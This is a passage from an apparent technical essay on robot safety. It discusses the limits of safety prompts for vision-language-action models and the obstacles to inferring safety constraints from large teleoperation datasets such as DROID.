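Written rules can cover dangers that never appeared in a robot's training data. A language model has probably read that liquid damages electronics, so it could apply a rule about spills to a laptop, a phone or a hospital monitor. But answering a question about safety is easier than controlling a robot arm safely. A rule against passing over a laptop doesn't specify when to brake, and the robot still needs a way to detect when it is about to break the rule. Current reward models often miss violations even after they happen.

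Putting the rules directly into a VLA's instruction is simpler, but VLAs can respond to unfamiliar wording with movements they learned in training. Huang, Huynh and colleagues tried a short safety prompt and a long one that described all eight of their safety categories, and they treat the results as exploratory. Such prompts can make a robot more cautious, but the effect may depend on how closely the wording matches the policy's training data.

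### Why not infer the rules from large datasets?

All of these remedies require someone to state the rule, label the danger or choose a model to judge it. Inverse constraint learning could instead learn from the operators' own caution. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) proposes inferring a constraint from demonstrations and training a filter to enforce it.

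However, researchers don't appear to have applied constraint inference to a teleoperation dataset as large as DROID or Open X-Embodiment. One obstacle is that the method in that paper assumes a known reward for each state, whereas robot datasets usually provide a short instruction instead. A general-purpose reward model could supply the rewards, but its mistakes would affect the inferred rules. If it scored a slow, gentle placement too low, the learner might infer a rule against faster placement.

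The method also trains a new policy each time the constraint changes. As in most IRL, each policy would need to practice in the recorded scenes or in a world model accurate enough to replace them. The world model would need to predict what happens when a robot breaks a rule, which the recordings seldom show.

Combining data from different robots creates another difficulty. Qadri and colleagues showed that an inferred constraint can depend on how quickly the demonstrator's robot could stop or turn. Data from 22 kinds of robot could therefore imply 22 different boundaries around the same laptop. DROID largely avoids this problem because its operators all used the same kind of arm, so it might be a better dataset to start with.

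Most constraint-learning experiments also give the learner positions and speeds, while these datasets consist mainly of images. Latent states could replace the missing measurements, but they may omit the detail the rule depends on, such as whether the cup is full.

Finally, the operators sometimes break the rules themselves. If they did so in 0.73% of cases, as on RoboCasa365, a rule that applied 1,000 times would be broken about seven times, which is enough for the stricter inference methods to reject it.
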